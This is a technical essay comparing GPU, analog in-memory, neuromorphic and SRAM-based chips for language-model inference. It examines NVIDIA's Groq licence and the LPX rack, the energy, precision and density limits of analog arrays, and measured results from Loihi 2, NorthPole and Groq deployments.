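Vendors' system-level claims are much higher than these ratios. According to an NVIDIA data sheet hosted by the reseller PNY, an eight-GPU Rubin server produces ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a B200 server when running the language model Kimi K2 Thinking. Peak 4-bit arithmetic per watt only about doubled between the two chips, and bandwidth per watt rose by a third at most. The rest of the gain probably comes from better software, faster links between chips, and comparing the servers at a response speed that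 the older one struggles to reach. NVIDIA also claims in the data sheet that Rubin can train a model with a quarter of the GPUs. That is close to the ratio of the chips' 4-bit peaks, but each Rubin GPU uses about twice the power.

### Changing models and existing software

Designing a specialised chip means guessing what models will look like several years later. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) mentions multi-year development cycles for some of its products, and a start-up with a new kind of memory is unlikely to be faster. Models change more quickly than that. Attention alone has gone from separate keys and values for every head to shared ones, and then to DeepSeek's compressed version. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* explains that when a fixed-function chip lacks a new operation, it has to send the data to a host processor and back, which can cancel out its savings.

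Ma and Patterson discuss diffusion models, which generate all the tokens together and then refine them over several passes. These models need more arithmetic but not more memory bandwidth. If they replaced models that generate one token at a time, chips designed for decode would lose much of their advantage, while a GPU would need only new software.

Still, multiplication by fixed weights has survived every change so far. Patel and Singh estimate that feed-forward networks account for about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and arithmetic, and these networks still consist mainly of such multiplications, including in mixture-of-experts models. A chip that did only this would have remained useful since the first transformers in 2017, provided it had enough memory. Groq's and Cerebras's early chips ran into trouble because models outgrew their memory, rather than because the operations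 changed. GPU-style chips also have difficulty with change. A TPU works best when the shape of its input is known in advance, and otherwise the software may have to pad the input or recompile the program.

GPUs also have an advantage in software. NVIDIA introduced CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2006 and has built many libraries on top of it. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to NVIDIA that CUDA makes it hard for customers to switch, which they regard as a competition problem. They quote its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2024 that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough." Huang was promoting his own product, but the chip is only part of an operator's costs, and a free chip that needs a year of programming can cost more than a GPU that works immediately.

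CUDA protects GPUs better in some markets than in others. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't use it, so a large enough company can evidently do without it. Inference is also easier to move than training. An operator that serves one model to millions of people can spread the cost of adapting it to new hardware over an enormous number of tokens, while researchers who train models change their code constantly and need most of it to work on the first attempt.

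### NVIDIA's Groq licence

Groq was one of the best-known companies trying to beat GPUs at inference. Like in-memory designs, its language processing unit (LPU) avoids fetching weights from off-chip memory. It keeps them in SRAM, but its arithmetic units are separate from the memory cells.

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that NVIDIA had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would move to NVIDIA. Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running its cloud service.

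Press reports put the price at $20 billion. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* lists $13 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion due within a year, and states that NVIDIA bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. In its accounts, NVIDIA valued the developed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, as goodwill, mainly for the workforce and future development. The $17 billion was about a month of NVIDIA's revenue, which The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports as $215.9 billion for the year.

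NVIDIA announced the Groq 3 LPX in March 2026, less than three months after the deal. That is far too little time to design a chip, so Groq must have done much of the work beforehand. By August the system was in full production, according to NVIDIA, and Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt it.

An LPX rack contains 256 LPUs and is meant to work alongside a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, called the Vera Rubin NVL72.

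| | LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Main working memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 40 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 315 PFLOPS | 1,260 PFLOPS |
| Critical intensity, operations per byte | 8 | 911 |

The last row shows the reason for the difference. With 8-bit weights, an LPU needs a batch of about four to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, while a Rubin GPU needs about 456. But the LPX rack has less than a hundredth of the memory. An 8-bit model with 2 trillion parameters would need the SRAM of 16 racks for its weights alone. The racks also contain ordinary DRAM, but reading weights from it would lose the speed that justifies the design.

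For large models, NVIDIA therefore splits the work within each layer. The GPUs handle prefill and store the KV cache. For each new token, they compute attention and send the result to the LPUs, which run the feed-forward network and send their output back. The feed-forward weights are fixed, so they can stay in the LPUs' SRAM, while the caches need the GPUs' larger memory. GPUs handle feed-forward layers well in large batches, but in small batches they spend most of their time fetching the weights. For smaller models, the LPUs can run the whole of decode, and NVIDIA reports that an outside test of this arrangement reached over 3,400 tokens per second on a 31-billion-parameter model.

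NVIDIA claims that the combined system delivers up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB200 NVL72, its previous generation of GPU rack. This is for a model with 2 trillion parameters and 400,000 tokens of context, running at 400 tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA describes its later results for a model of this size as projections. The comparison is also with an older system running at a speed it wasn't designed for, so the figure doesn't show how much LPX adds to Rubin. NVIDIA's revenue estimates give a rough idea of that. It estimates that Rubin alone could earn up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt, and up to ten times with LPX. Those estimates assume that customers will pay more for fast tokens, up to $150 per million in NVIDIA's example.

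The deal is good evidence that incumbents can absorb a competing idea quickly. It is weaker evidence for the GPU itself, because NVIDIA has in effect accepted that GPUs alone aren't the best hardware for fast decode. Warren and Blumenthal argue that the licence removed a competitor as well as spreading its technology. They call the deal an acquisition in all but name, and cite a report that OpenAI's talks about using Groq's chips ended after NVIDIA announced the deal.

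Groq's chip was also relatively easy for NVIDIA to adopt, because it is a digital chip made from ordinary logic and SRAM, and NVIDIA could attach it to existing racks. Processing-in-memory (PIM) would require a memory maker to change its DRAM dies, and stacked analog flash would require a manufacturing process that neither NVIDIA nor its usual logic-chip suppliers have in production.

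## Whether the advantage of analog arrays survives in a full system

Efficiency figures for analog chips usually describe a tile, meaning one memory array with its input drivers and output converters. A working language model also needs attention, digital functions between layers, links between chips and memory for the KV cache. These all use energy, however efficient the arrays are.

### Measured tiles beside current GPUs

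Narayanan and colleagues compared their 3D-flash prototype with earlier chips. The error column gives the typical error of one matrix-vector multiplication as a percentage of the largest output.

| Chip | Logic process | Tile TOPS/W | Error | Weights per mm² | Accuracy lost on chip, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM–Micron 3D flash | 14 nm | 4.2 | 4.1% | 4.8 million | 0.43 and 3.23 (images) |
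| IBM phase-change, speech chip | 14 nm | 20 | 7.4% | 66,000 | 0.9 (speech) |
| IBM phase-change, Hermes | 14 nm | 9.76 | 2.7% | 28,000 | 0.86 (images) |
| Resistive RAM | 65 nm | 20.7 | About 7% | 3,900 | 1.6 (handwritten digits) |
| NOR flash | 40 nm | 5.2 | Not given | 410,000 | Not given |

GPUs are competitive with these chips. At peak speed, NVIDIA's B200 reaches 4.5 TOPS/W at 8 bits and 9 at 4 bits, and Rubin reaches 7.6 to 9.7 at 8 bits and 15 to 19 at 4 bits. The flash prototype takes 8-bit inputs, but its weights are about as accurate as 3-bit digital ones, so a fair comparison lies between the two GPU formats. On peak arithmetic, the prototype is roughly level with the B200 at best and behind Rubin. Only the speech chip and the resistive-RAM chip beat Rubin at 4 bits, and they have the largest errors in the table.

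But a GPU's power limit covers its memory stacks and everything else on the board, while the power figure for a tile leaves these out. Narayanan and colleagues measured power while the chip ran a handful of multiplications in an endless loop, so the tile never had to wait for data from elsewhere.

The GPU figure is also too favorable because it assumes that the arithmetic units are always busy. When serving one user (batch 1), a Rubin GPU reaches about 0.2% of its peak, while an analog tile loses no efficiency. The analog chips also use much older manufacturing processes. A newer process would improve their digital circuits, but converters usually benefit less.

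IBM's speech system spread 45 million weights over more than 140 million phase-change devices on five chips. According to the review *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, the best of the five reached 12.4 TOPS/W, which is 38% below the tile figure. Efficiency tended to rise with the number of weights stored on a chip, and the best chip held the most, so a model that fills less of its arrays would be less efficient.

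Waiting could use more energy than any of this. The flash prototype's speed and efficiency imply that one block of arrays draws about 0.7 watts, so the 320 blocks needed for 8 billion weights would draw about 220 watts when all are busy. Multiplying by every weight once takes 17 microseconds and about 4 millijoules. If attention and communication stretch the time per token to 1 millisecond, and a waiting block draws a tenth of its active power, waiting would use 22 millijoules, nearly six times as much as the multiplications.

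Even so, 26 millijoules is far less than the roughly 850 that an A100 needs for the same layers when it serves a single user. The analog advantage would shrink from more than 200-fold to about 33-fold. Engineers could reduce the waste by switching off idle circuits or by using the arrays to process other users' tokens.

System studies project large savings too. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites a projection of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models that fit on the chip. Like the 1,000-fold gain that IBM simulated for mixture-of-experts models, this makes sense only if the A100 spends most of its time waiting for memory. To achieve the same gain over an A100 running at its 16-bit peak, the analog system would need 31 to 109 TOPS/W, more than any analog tile in the table.

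### What precision costs

In the flash prototype, each output is the sum of 512 products of an 8-bit input and a 4-bit weight. The largest possible total is about 2 million, which takes 21 bits to write down exactly. An 8-bit converter can distinguish only 256 levels, so it discards most of that detail.

A more precise converter would keep more of it, but the prototype's converters work by counting, and each extra bit doubles the number of counts. The converter then has to run for twice as long or count twice as fast. *Analog Foundation Models*, from IBM, gives the general rule that the power and area of analog circuits grow exponentially with precision.

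Suppose that 8-bit converters use half the energy of a tile with an efficiency of 4.2 TOPS/W. Moving to 12 bits multiplies the converters' energy use by 16, so the tile uses 8.5 times as much energy in total and its efficiency falls to 0.5 TOPS/W. A B200 running at 8 bits is nine times as efficient.

Narayanan and colleagues observed the same trade-off on their chip, where shorter reads saved energy but increased the error. The 4.2 TOPS/W figure comes from a fairly short read of 360 nanoseconds, at which the errors match those of 3-bit weights.

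Large layers have a further problem because they don't fit in one array. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs eight arrays of 512 rows for each set of outputs. Each array converts its partial total to a digital value, and digital circuits add up the eight results, so the chip rounds eight times instead of once.

The columns in an array often share one converter range as well. If one column produces much larger totals than the rest, the designer can either widen the range, which makes the steps coarser for all the other columns, or cut off the large values. Giving each column its own range would solve this, but Karfakis and Gupta note that separate ranges need reference circuits about as large as the converters.

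### How circuit errors become wrong answers

Converters account for only part of the error. A cell never reaches exactly its target conductance, and its current fluctuates from one read to the next. In phase-change memory, conductance also drifts downwards over time. The chip can correct for the average drift by multiplying an array's outputs by a constant, but cells drift by different amounts, and the remaining differences distort the weights.

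Wires add an error that grows with the size of the array. If a wire has resistance r between neighbouring cells and each of its n cells draws a current i, the voltage lost by the far end is

r × i × n × (n + 1) / 2.

Leroux and colleagues assume a wire resistance of 2 ohms per cell in their simulated circuits. If each cell drew 1 microamp, the voltage drop along a wire would be 4 millivolts with 64 cells and 263 millivolts with 512, more than half the 500 millivolts at which the flash prototype reads its cells. This is why they limit their arrays to 64 by 64. Larger arrays need cells that draw much less current or wires with lower resistance.

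Whether such errors matter depends on the network. Narayanan and colleagues put all 11 million weights of an image classifier on the flash prototype. The chip did the multiplications for these weights, and software did the rest. Accuracy fell from 96.39% to 95.96% on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and from 79.8% to 76.57% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

Analog hardware increased the number of mistakes by 12% on CIFAR-10 and by 16% on CIFAR-100. The loss on CIFAR-100 looks much worse mainly because the classifier already made far more mistakes on that test. These results are better evidence than the 4.1% error in the table, for which the team used artificial data with half the weights and nine-tenths of the inputs set to zero.

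### Language models on simulated analog hardware

Language models are more sensitive to analog errors. Karfakis and Gupta, at the University of California, Los Angeles, simulated resistive-RAM arrays with 6-bit converters as they would behave one day after programming. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, averaged 74.4% across four multiple-choice tests when run in ordinary digital arithmetic and 27.0% when run on the simulated arrays. Most of the questions have four options, so 27.0% is little better than guessing.

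Their remedy changes how the chip represents each layer without changing what the layer computes. Before programming, software mixes the weights of different outputs so that no single column carries a very large total. For example, a suitable mixture turns four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the converters need to cover only half the range and can use steps half as large. Digital circuits then reverse the mixing. The method also mixes inputs within each array and subtracts each input's average value, whose contribution the chip can calculate in advance.

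With these changes Phi-4 recovered to 72.2%, and the extra digital work came to less than 1% of the model's operations. Smaller models recovered less well. When the team simulated arrays left for five days without reprogramming, image models lost at most 1.7 points, but a language model with 1.7 billion parameters lost more.

In *Analog Foundation Models*, IBM retrains a copy of a model on text generated by the original. The copy learns to reproduce the original's predictions while software adds random noise to its weights, typically 2 to 3% of the largest weight in the same channel. The results improved as the training text grew from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, then levelled off. Twenty billion tokens is less than 1% of the text used to train the original models. With noise taken from real analog hardware, the retrained models did about as well as digital ones with 4-bit weights and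 8-bit inputs.

IBM found that the usual methods for preparing models for low-precision digital chips didn't help. A model trained with rounded weights learns to cope with one fixed set of rounding errors, whereas analog errors are random and differ between chips. Karfakis and Gupta's results suggest that retraining may still be avoidable. They repeated IBM's tests with the same noise level:

| Model | Unmodified | IBM's retraining | Karfakis and Gupta, no retraining |
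|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) trains small additional matrices instead of the whole model. Under analog noise, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.0% on a reasoning task before this training and 70.7% after it, still about 15 points below the digital version. Tasks that need long chains of reasoning may be harder to protect from noise than multiple-choice questions, since an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

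These language-model results all come from simulation. According to *Analog Foundation Models*, researchers had validated noise-tolerant training on analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million parameters. Phi-4 has 280 times that number. The simulations draw on measurements of real devices, but a complete chip can have faults that the noise model omits, and a large model would need many chips with different faults.

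### Silicon for a trillion weights

An analog chip has to store the whole model, so its density limits the size of the model it can run. The next table shows the area needed to store a trillion weights at the measured densities. For comparison, a 300 mm wafer has an area of about 0.07 square metres.

| Memory | Silicon area | 300 mm wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 3D flash | 0.2 m² | 3 |
| NOR flash | 2.4 m² | 34 |
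| Phase-change, speech chip | 15 m² | 210 |
| Phase-change, Hermes | 35 m² | 490 |
| Resistive RAM | 250 m² | 3,500 |

The Hermes row may understate the chip's weight density. Narayanan and colleagues list 4 million weights and an effective area of 40.7 square millimetres, which would give about 100,000 weights per square millimetre instead of 28,000. The lower figure implies an area of about 146 square millimetres, which is probably the whole die. At the higher density, a trillion weights would take about 140 wafers, which is still impractical.

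The density figure for 3D flash depends on an estimated area of 5 square millimetres, which covers the converters, input drivers, working memory and control circuits. The prototype is considerably larger because it reuses older parts. Narayanan and colleagues expect a purpose-built version to be smaller than their estimate, since it could omit much of the test circuitry, but it would also need links between arrays, which the prototype lacks.

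A data centre could conceivably use three wafers to hold a trillion weights. But at 4 bits each, the same weights take up 500 GB and would fit in the memory of two Rubin GPUs. The analog system would have far more reading capacity than those two GPUs, but an operator would have to keep it busy to justify using so much silicon.

### Four headline claims

Some papers and press reports claim much larger gains. Leroux and colleagues claim that computing attention in gain cells, a capacitor-based memory that a chip can rewrite quickly, cuts latency by up to two orders of magnitude and energy use by up to four compared with GPUs. In 2025, a Peking University group led by Zhong Sun described an equation solver based on resistive memory in *Nature Electronics*, projecting gains of 1,000 times in throughput and 100 times in energy efficiency. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster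 than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes another Peking University chip. According to New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%*, a memristor from the University of Cambridge could save more than 70% of the energy used in computing.

| Claim | Task | Baseline | What the figure covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-cell attention | Attention in GPT-2 | NVIDIA H100 and two smaller GPUs | Attention only | Simulated circuit, measured GPUs |
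| Equation solver | Solving matrix equations | Digital processors at the same precision | The solver | Small problems on chips, projected gains |
| "478 times faster" | Reconstructing brain surfaces | NVIDIA A100 systems | Speed, no energy figure | Working 40 nm chip, according to its developers |
| "70% less energy" | None | None given | Unclear | Single devices |

The gain-cell result is the only one of the four about language models. For one attention head with a window of 1,024 tokens, the simulated circuit takes 65 nanoseconds and uses 6.1 nanojoules per token. About two-thirds of that energy goes to digital control and routing, and less than a third to the analog arrays and their readout. Leroux and colleagues calculate a 100-fold gain in speed and a 70,000-fold reduction in energy compared with an H100, after subtracting the power that the GPU draws at rest.

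Twelve such heads would use 73 nanojoules, so the ratio implies about 5 millijoules on the H100. The keys and values for this job take up only 3.1 MB at 16 bits. At the A100's 105 picojoules per byte, fetching them from HBM takes 0.33 millijoules, a fifteenth as much. The GPU therefore seems to have spent most of its energy on things other than moving the cache, as one would expect for such a small job. Against the fetch alone, the energy advantage would be about 4,500-fold. It would fall to about 1,100-fold if the GPU stored its cache at 4 bits, which is still more than the 3 bits in the gain cells. That is still very large, if a real chip can match the simulation.

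The circuit's accuracy was fairly close to that of the public models. It replaces the usual softmax function with a simpler one, so an existing model needs some adaptation. On GPT-2, the circuit version averaged 41.8%, compared with 43.0% for the public model and 41.5% for a software version the team trained for the same number of steps. On the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the circuit version scored 51.7% and the public model 55.1%.

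The equation solver finds a rough solution with an analog circuit, then corrects it in several rounds until it reaches 24-bit precision. Sun's group demonstrated this on 16-by-16 matrices and proposed it for signal processing in wireless networks with many antennas. The method addresses the precision problem, but running a language model requires multiplying by matrices, not solving equations with them. The repeated corrections would also take time and energy that an ordinary layer doesn't need.

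Chik reports that the second Peking University chip ran 50 to 478 times as fast as A100 systems and finished in under half a second. The slowest GPU run would then have taken up to four minutes. An A100 can perform tens of quadrillions of operations in that time, so the GPU was probably running a program that used its arithmetic units poorly, or a different method. The chip may be very useful to surgeons, but the speedup can't be generalized to AI models.

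The Cambridge device is at the earliest stage. It switches with currents as low as 10 picoamps, can hold hundreds of conductance levels, and varies little from device to device. Better uniformity would directly reduce the errors described above. The low switching energy would matter less for inference, because a chip that holds fixed weights rarely writes them. Manufacturing is also a problem, because the process needs about 700°C, well above what standard chip production tolerates. New Atlas attributes the 70% figure to the researchers and mentions no system in which anyone measured it.

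### What faster attention does to a whole model

Even a perfect attention circuit leaves the other layers as they were. Amdahl's law gives the overall effect. If a part that takes a share p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

However large s is, the result can't exceed 1 / (1 − p).

The table applies this to a model with the dimensions of Llama-3 8B on a Rubin GPU, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit caches. It assumes that running time depends only on the amount of data fetched, that attention becomes 100 times faster, and that attention's energy use falls to almost nothing. The energy column uses the A100's component figures. The last column scales up Leroux and colleagues' estimate of half a square millimetre per attention head, without stacking.

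| Requests and context | Attention's share of time | Whole model faster by | Energy lower by | Area of gain-cell circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 4,000 tokens | 6% | 1.07 times | 1.07 times | 1,000 mm² |
| 1 request, 128,000 tokens | 68% | 3.1 times | 3.1 times | 33,000 mm² |
| 100 requests, 4,000 tokens each | 87% | 7.2 times | 3.9 times | 100,000 mm² |
| 16 requests, 128,000 tokens each | 97% | 26 times | 29 times | 520,000 mm² |

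For a short conversation with one user, a 100-fold speedup in attention makes the whole model 7% faster. The gains are much larger with many users or long contexts, but the arrays also need much more silicon because every request needs its own cells. The arrays for the third row would take up more than a whole wafer. Leroux and colleagues expect that stacking the cells could shrink the arrays about tenfold. With a smaller, 4-bit cache on the GPU, the speed gain in the third row drops from 7.2 to 2.6 times.

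The slower layers also affect the attention circuit, because its gain cells leak between tokens. Leroux and colleagues simulated silicon cells that lose about 63% of their stored voltage in 5 milliseconds. They assumed a new token every 0.78 microseconds, the time attention alone would take in GPT-2's 12 layers. In their supplementary tests, predictions began to worsen noticeably when the time between tokens exceeded a thousandth of the cell's decay time.

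A service that produces 400 tokens per second has 2.5 milliseconds between tokens, which is half the decay time of the silicon cells. The cells would lose almost all their stored data within a few tokens. Cells made from oxide semiconductors can hold data about a thousand times longer, which would be enough at 400 tokens per second but not at 50. Training a model to tolerate more leakage might help, as the team suggests. The chip could also keep rewriting the cells from a digital copy, but that would bring back some of the data movement the circuit is meant to avoid.

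### The missing measurement

One experiment could replace most of these estimates. Researchers would put a language model with several billion weights on analog chips, add the digital hardware needed for attention and the remaining functions, and measure the server's total electricity use while it answers ordinary prompts. They would report joules per output token at several batch sizes and context lengths. They would also need to test accuracy on the first day and a week later, without reprogramming the arrays in between. They should compare the results with those of the same model at 4 bits on a current GPU, under the same limit on response time.

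The energy overhead of a full analog system would matter most for medium and large batches. At a batch of 100, fetching and multiplying by 8 billion fixed weights takes about 19 millijoules per token on an A100 and an estimated 4 on the flash arrays. The analog advantage would therefore disappear if overhead, such as idle circuits and communication between hundreds of arrays, reached about 15 millijoules per token. The margin would be smaller against a newer GPU. For a single user it is over 800 millijoules, so an analog system could have much higher overhead and still use less energy than the A100.

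## What has been measured on language models

IBM researchers have run ALBERT, a small language model, on an analog chip, but the analog results for models with billions of parameters come from simulation. Several digital chips have run larger models. Samsung's processing-in-memory systems rely on an ordinary processor for much of the work. Intel's Loihi 2, IBM's NorthPole and Groq's LPU keep the weights in local memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Their results are hard to compare because the models range from 370 million to 70 billion parameters, and the power figures cover anything from cards alone to whole servers.

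### A small language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a model with 370 million parameters that avoids matrix multiplication. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a constant, so the chip only has to add an input, subtract it or skip it. In place of attention, each layer has a state of fixed size, which it updates for every token:

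h[t] = f × h[t−1] + (1 − f) × c

Here h is the stored state, c is new information computed from the current token, and f is the share of the old state that the layer keeps. The layer has no KV cache, so a long context takes no more time or memory per token than a short one. This design suits Loihi 2, whose neurons already store a state.

The model has 24 blocks. The team first put one block on one chip and estimated from it that all 24 would reach 71 tokens per second at 59 millijoules per token. When they put all 24 blocks on 24 chips, they measured 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules per token, which is 1.7 times slower than the estimate and nearly seven times the energy per token.

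During generation, most of the energy goes to idle chips. With a single request, only one chip works at a time, but the system still draws about 17 watts. During prefill, a token enters at every timestep and all the chips are busy. The system then draws about 25 watts but processes 160 times as many tokens per second, so energy falls to 3.7 millijoules per token. Serving many users at once might bring generation closer to that figure, but Abreu and colleagues tested only one request at a time.

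Abreu and colleagues mainly compared Loihi 2 with NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, which ran two transformers with 400 and 500 million parameters at 16-bit precision. With a 500-token context, the Jetson generated 13 to 14 tokens per second and used 720 to 790 millijoules per token. Loihi 2 had about three times the throughput and used about half the energy per token, though they call these results preliminary.

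The larger of the two transformers, from Alibaba's Qwen family, is a much better model. It averaged 51.1% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 39.8% for a GPU simulation of the version prepared for Loihi 2. Guessing would score about 33%. Most of the difference probably comes from Qwen's training, since a transformer of the same size and from the same earlier study as the Loihi model scored 41.1%.

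The Loihi 2 system also lacks the output layer, which turns the model's final state into a choice of token. The team estimates that this layer needs seven more chips. If each drew as much power as the current chips, energy would rise to about 520 millijoules per token, and the advantage over the Jetson would shrink from about 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold.

Abreu and colleagues report a larger advantage, about 14-fold, over an H100 running a transformer of the same size. But their H100 generated only 22 tokens per second, and IBM got 406 from the same type of GPU with a model eight times larger, so the 14-fold figure reflects the software more than the chips.

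### The 37-fold and 16-fold projections

In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (August 2026), Richter, Lin and colleagues trained the same 370-million-parameter model further so that it would send fewer messages. They projected up to 37 times the throughput of a Jetson and one-sixteenth of the energy per token. A filter in front of each matrix sets every activation between −Δ and Δ to zero, and the threshold Δ is learned separately for each matrix. Their sparsest version skips 80% of the weight operations in the 24 blocks and loses about two points of average accuracy.

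They didn't run this version on Loihi 2. They took the 24-chip measurements of the ordinary model and multiplied the throughput by

1 / (0.8 + 0.2 × ρ) × 1 / r,

where r is the share of weight operations that remain and ρ is the share of activations that still have to travel between chips. The 0.2 comes from an estimate that communication had reduced throughput by 20%. For generation, r is 0.20 and ρ is 0.67, which gives a factor of 5.4. This raises the projected throughput to 224 tokens per second and lowers the energy to 75 millijoules per token.

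The figures of 37 and 16 are for prefill of a 500-token prompt, compared with the Qwen model on the Jetson. The Jetson is inefficient with prompts this short. At 8,000 tokens, where the Jetson does best, the projected advantages fall to 6-fold in throughput and 4-fold in energy. For generation with a 500-token context, the advantages are about 17-fold and 10-fold.

The formula also assumes that running time falls in proportion to the number of weight operations, but Yik and colleagues found that neuron updates can become the bottleneck on Loihi 2. I would treat the projections as upper limits until somebody runs the sparse model on the chips.

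### How NorthPole holds a model

NorthPole's design follows the brain in placing memory next to computation, but the chip does ordinary dense arithmetic without spikes. Its 256 cores have 0.75 MB of SRAM each, or 192 MB in total, and another 32 MB buffers data entering and leaving the chip. The cores can read their memory at a combined 13 TB/s, four times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Weights and KV caches stay in this 224 MB while the model runs.

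A single NorthPole chip can't hold a useful language model, so IBM connects many of them in a chain. In the 2024 paper *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 cards with one chip each. Each of the model's 14 layers has its own card, and the output layer uses the other two.

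One layer and its cache fit tightly, taking up 168 of the 192 MB. The layer's weights, about 218 million of them, take up 109 MB at 4 bits each. The cache takes up another 59 MB for 28 users with 2,048 tokens each, at 1 kilobyte per token (eight key-value heads, with 128 numbers each for keys and values, at half a byte per number). The cards pass only a vector of 4,096 numbers to each other, which the slots of an ordinary server can easily handle.

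This system produced 28,356 tokens per second, so each of the 28 users got a new token every 0.99 milliseconds. The 16 cards drew 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, excluding the host server.

IBM trained the model further so it would work at 4 bits. On a Python programming test, the NorthPole version scored 29.2%, close to the 30.0% that the 16-bit original scored on a GPU.

### The 288-card rack

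*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 18 servers with 288 NorthPole cards. The rack can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations and caches. Each copy needs 84 cards in six servers. Each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds, and the rack draws about 30 kilowatts.

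The 28 users mentioned in the paper's summary share one copy of the model, not the whole rack, although this is clear only from the detailed results. That copy produced 10,341 tokens per second, roughly the total for 28 users each receiving one token every 2.8 milliseconds. A full rack runs three copies and therefore serves 84 users. The team measured 10.0 kilowatts for one copy and multiplied by three to get the rack's power.

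If the time spent on prompts counts too, as it does in the result for the 3-billion-parameter model, one copy produces 9,552 tokens per second and uses 1.05 joules per token. That is 44 times as much energy per token as the smaller system uses, although the model is less than three times as large.

| | 3-billion model | 8-billion model | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power counted per card | 42 W, card only | 119 W, share of the whole server | 2.8 times |
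| Number of cards | 16 | 84 | 5.3 times |
| Output tokens per second | 28,356 | 9,552 | 3.0 times |

The first row reflects only a difference in which equipment the energy figures include. If the smaller system's server drew about 1.7 kilowatts, as much as one of the rack's servers, counting it would raise that system's figure from 0.024 to about 0.059 joules per token.

The other two rows reflect a real problem with the larger model. It forms a chain of about 81 steps, with two cards for each of its 40 layers and four more sharing the output layer. With 28 users and one token in progress for each, at most about a third of the steps can be busy. The smaller model has about 15 steps, so 28 users can keep nearly all of them busy.

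The results with a longer context support this explanation. At 4,096 tokens per user, the cards have room for only 14 users' caches, and throughput falls by half while the time per token stays at 2.8 milliseconds. If the chain were full, having fewer users would shorten the wait for each one. Assuming power stays the same, energy doubles to about 2.1 joules per token. More users would make better use of the cards, but their caches would not fit.

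The model averaged 56.8% on 19 tests when run on NorthPole and 56.4% in its original 16-bit form, so it lost no measurable accuracy. To reach that accuracy, DeBole and colleagues had to fine-tune the low-precision version for up to two weeks on eight H100s.

### Groq's deployment for a 70-billion-parameter model

Groq's first LPU has about 230 MB of SRAM, nearly the same as NorthPole, but reads it at 80 TB/s. Patel and Singh report that running Llama 2 or 3 with 70 billion parameters takes about 576 of these chips in nine racks. Each user gets about 300 tokens per second, which they say is roughly ten times the speed of an H100. They report energy use of 1 to 3 joules per token but don't state the batch size, the context length or which parts of the system the figure covers.

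The energy figure can't be for a single user. At 300 tokens per second, 1 to 3 joules per token is 300 to 900 watts, or at most 1.6 watts per chip. If we assume each chip draws 100 watts, the system would need 64 to 192 simultaneous users to reach that efficiency, and with one user it would use 192 joules per token. Machines that keep their weights in SRAM can be fast without batching, but they are energy-efficient only when many users share the chips.

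### The limits of SRAM

The 576 chips have 132 GB of SRAM in total, less than the 192 GB of HBM on a single B200 GPU. Newer chips help a little. The 256 LPUs in NVIDIA's Groq-based LPX rack hold 128 GB, nearly as much SRAM as those nine racks. SambaNova, another start-up, avoids the capacity problem by combining SRAM with HBM and ordinary DRAM. Patel and Singh report that it can serve a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 chips.

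For NorthPole, DeBole and colleagues list the cards needed for four models.

| Model | NorthPole cards | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Granite, 3 billion parameters | 16 | 1 |
| Granite, 8 billion | 84 | 6 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 20 billion | 104 | 7 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 120 billion | 440 | 28 |

The two gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. In the plan for dividing up the larger one, the experts in each layer fill 11 cards and the whole system takes up two racks. The paper's speed and power measurements are for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger gpt-oss model also fits on one workstation GPU with 96 GB of memory, and Wes Armour's group at Oxford has run it that way.

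At the same ratio of cards to parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 3,700 cards in 13 racks. The chips on those cards would have a total area of about 42 wafers, compared with three for IBM's analog 3D flash. NorthPole is made with an old manufacturing process, but a newer one would make the chip only somewhat denser.

Long contexts are another difficulty. On the 3-billion-parameter system, a single user with a 128,000-token context would need 131 MB of cache on every card, but the weights leave only 83 MB free. Using more cards per layer would solve this but make the chain even longer or wider. The two published settings for the 8-billion-parameter model both hold 57,344 tokens of cache in total, less than half of one 128,000-token context.

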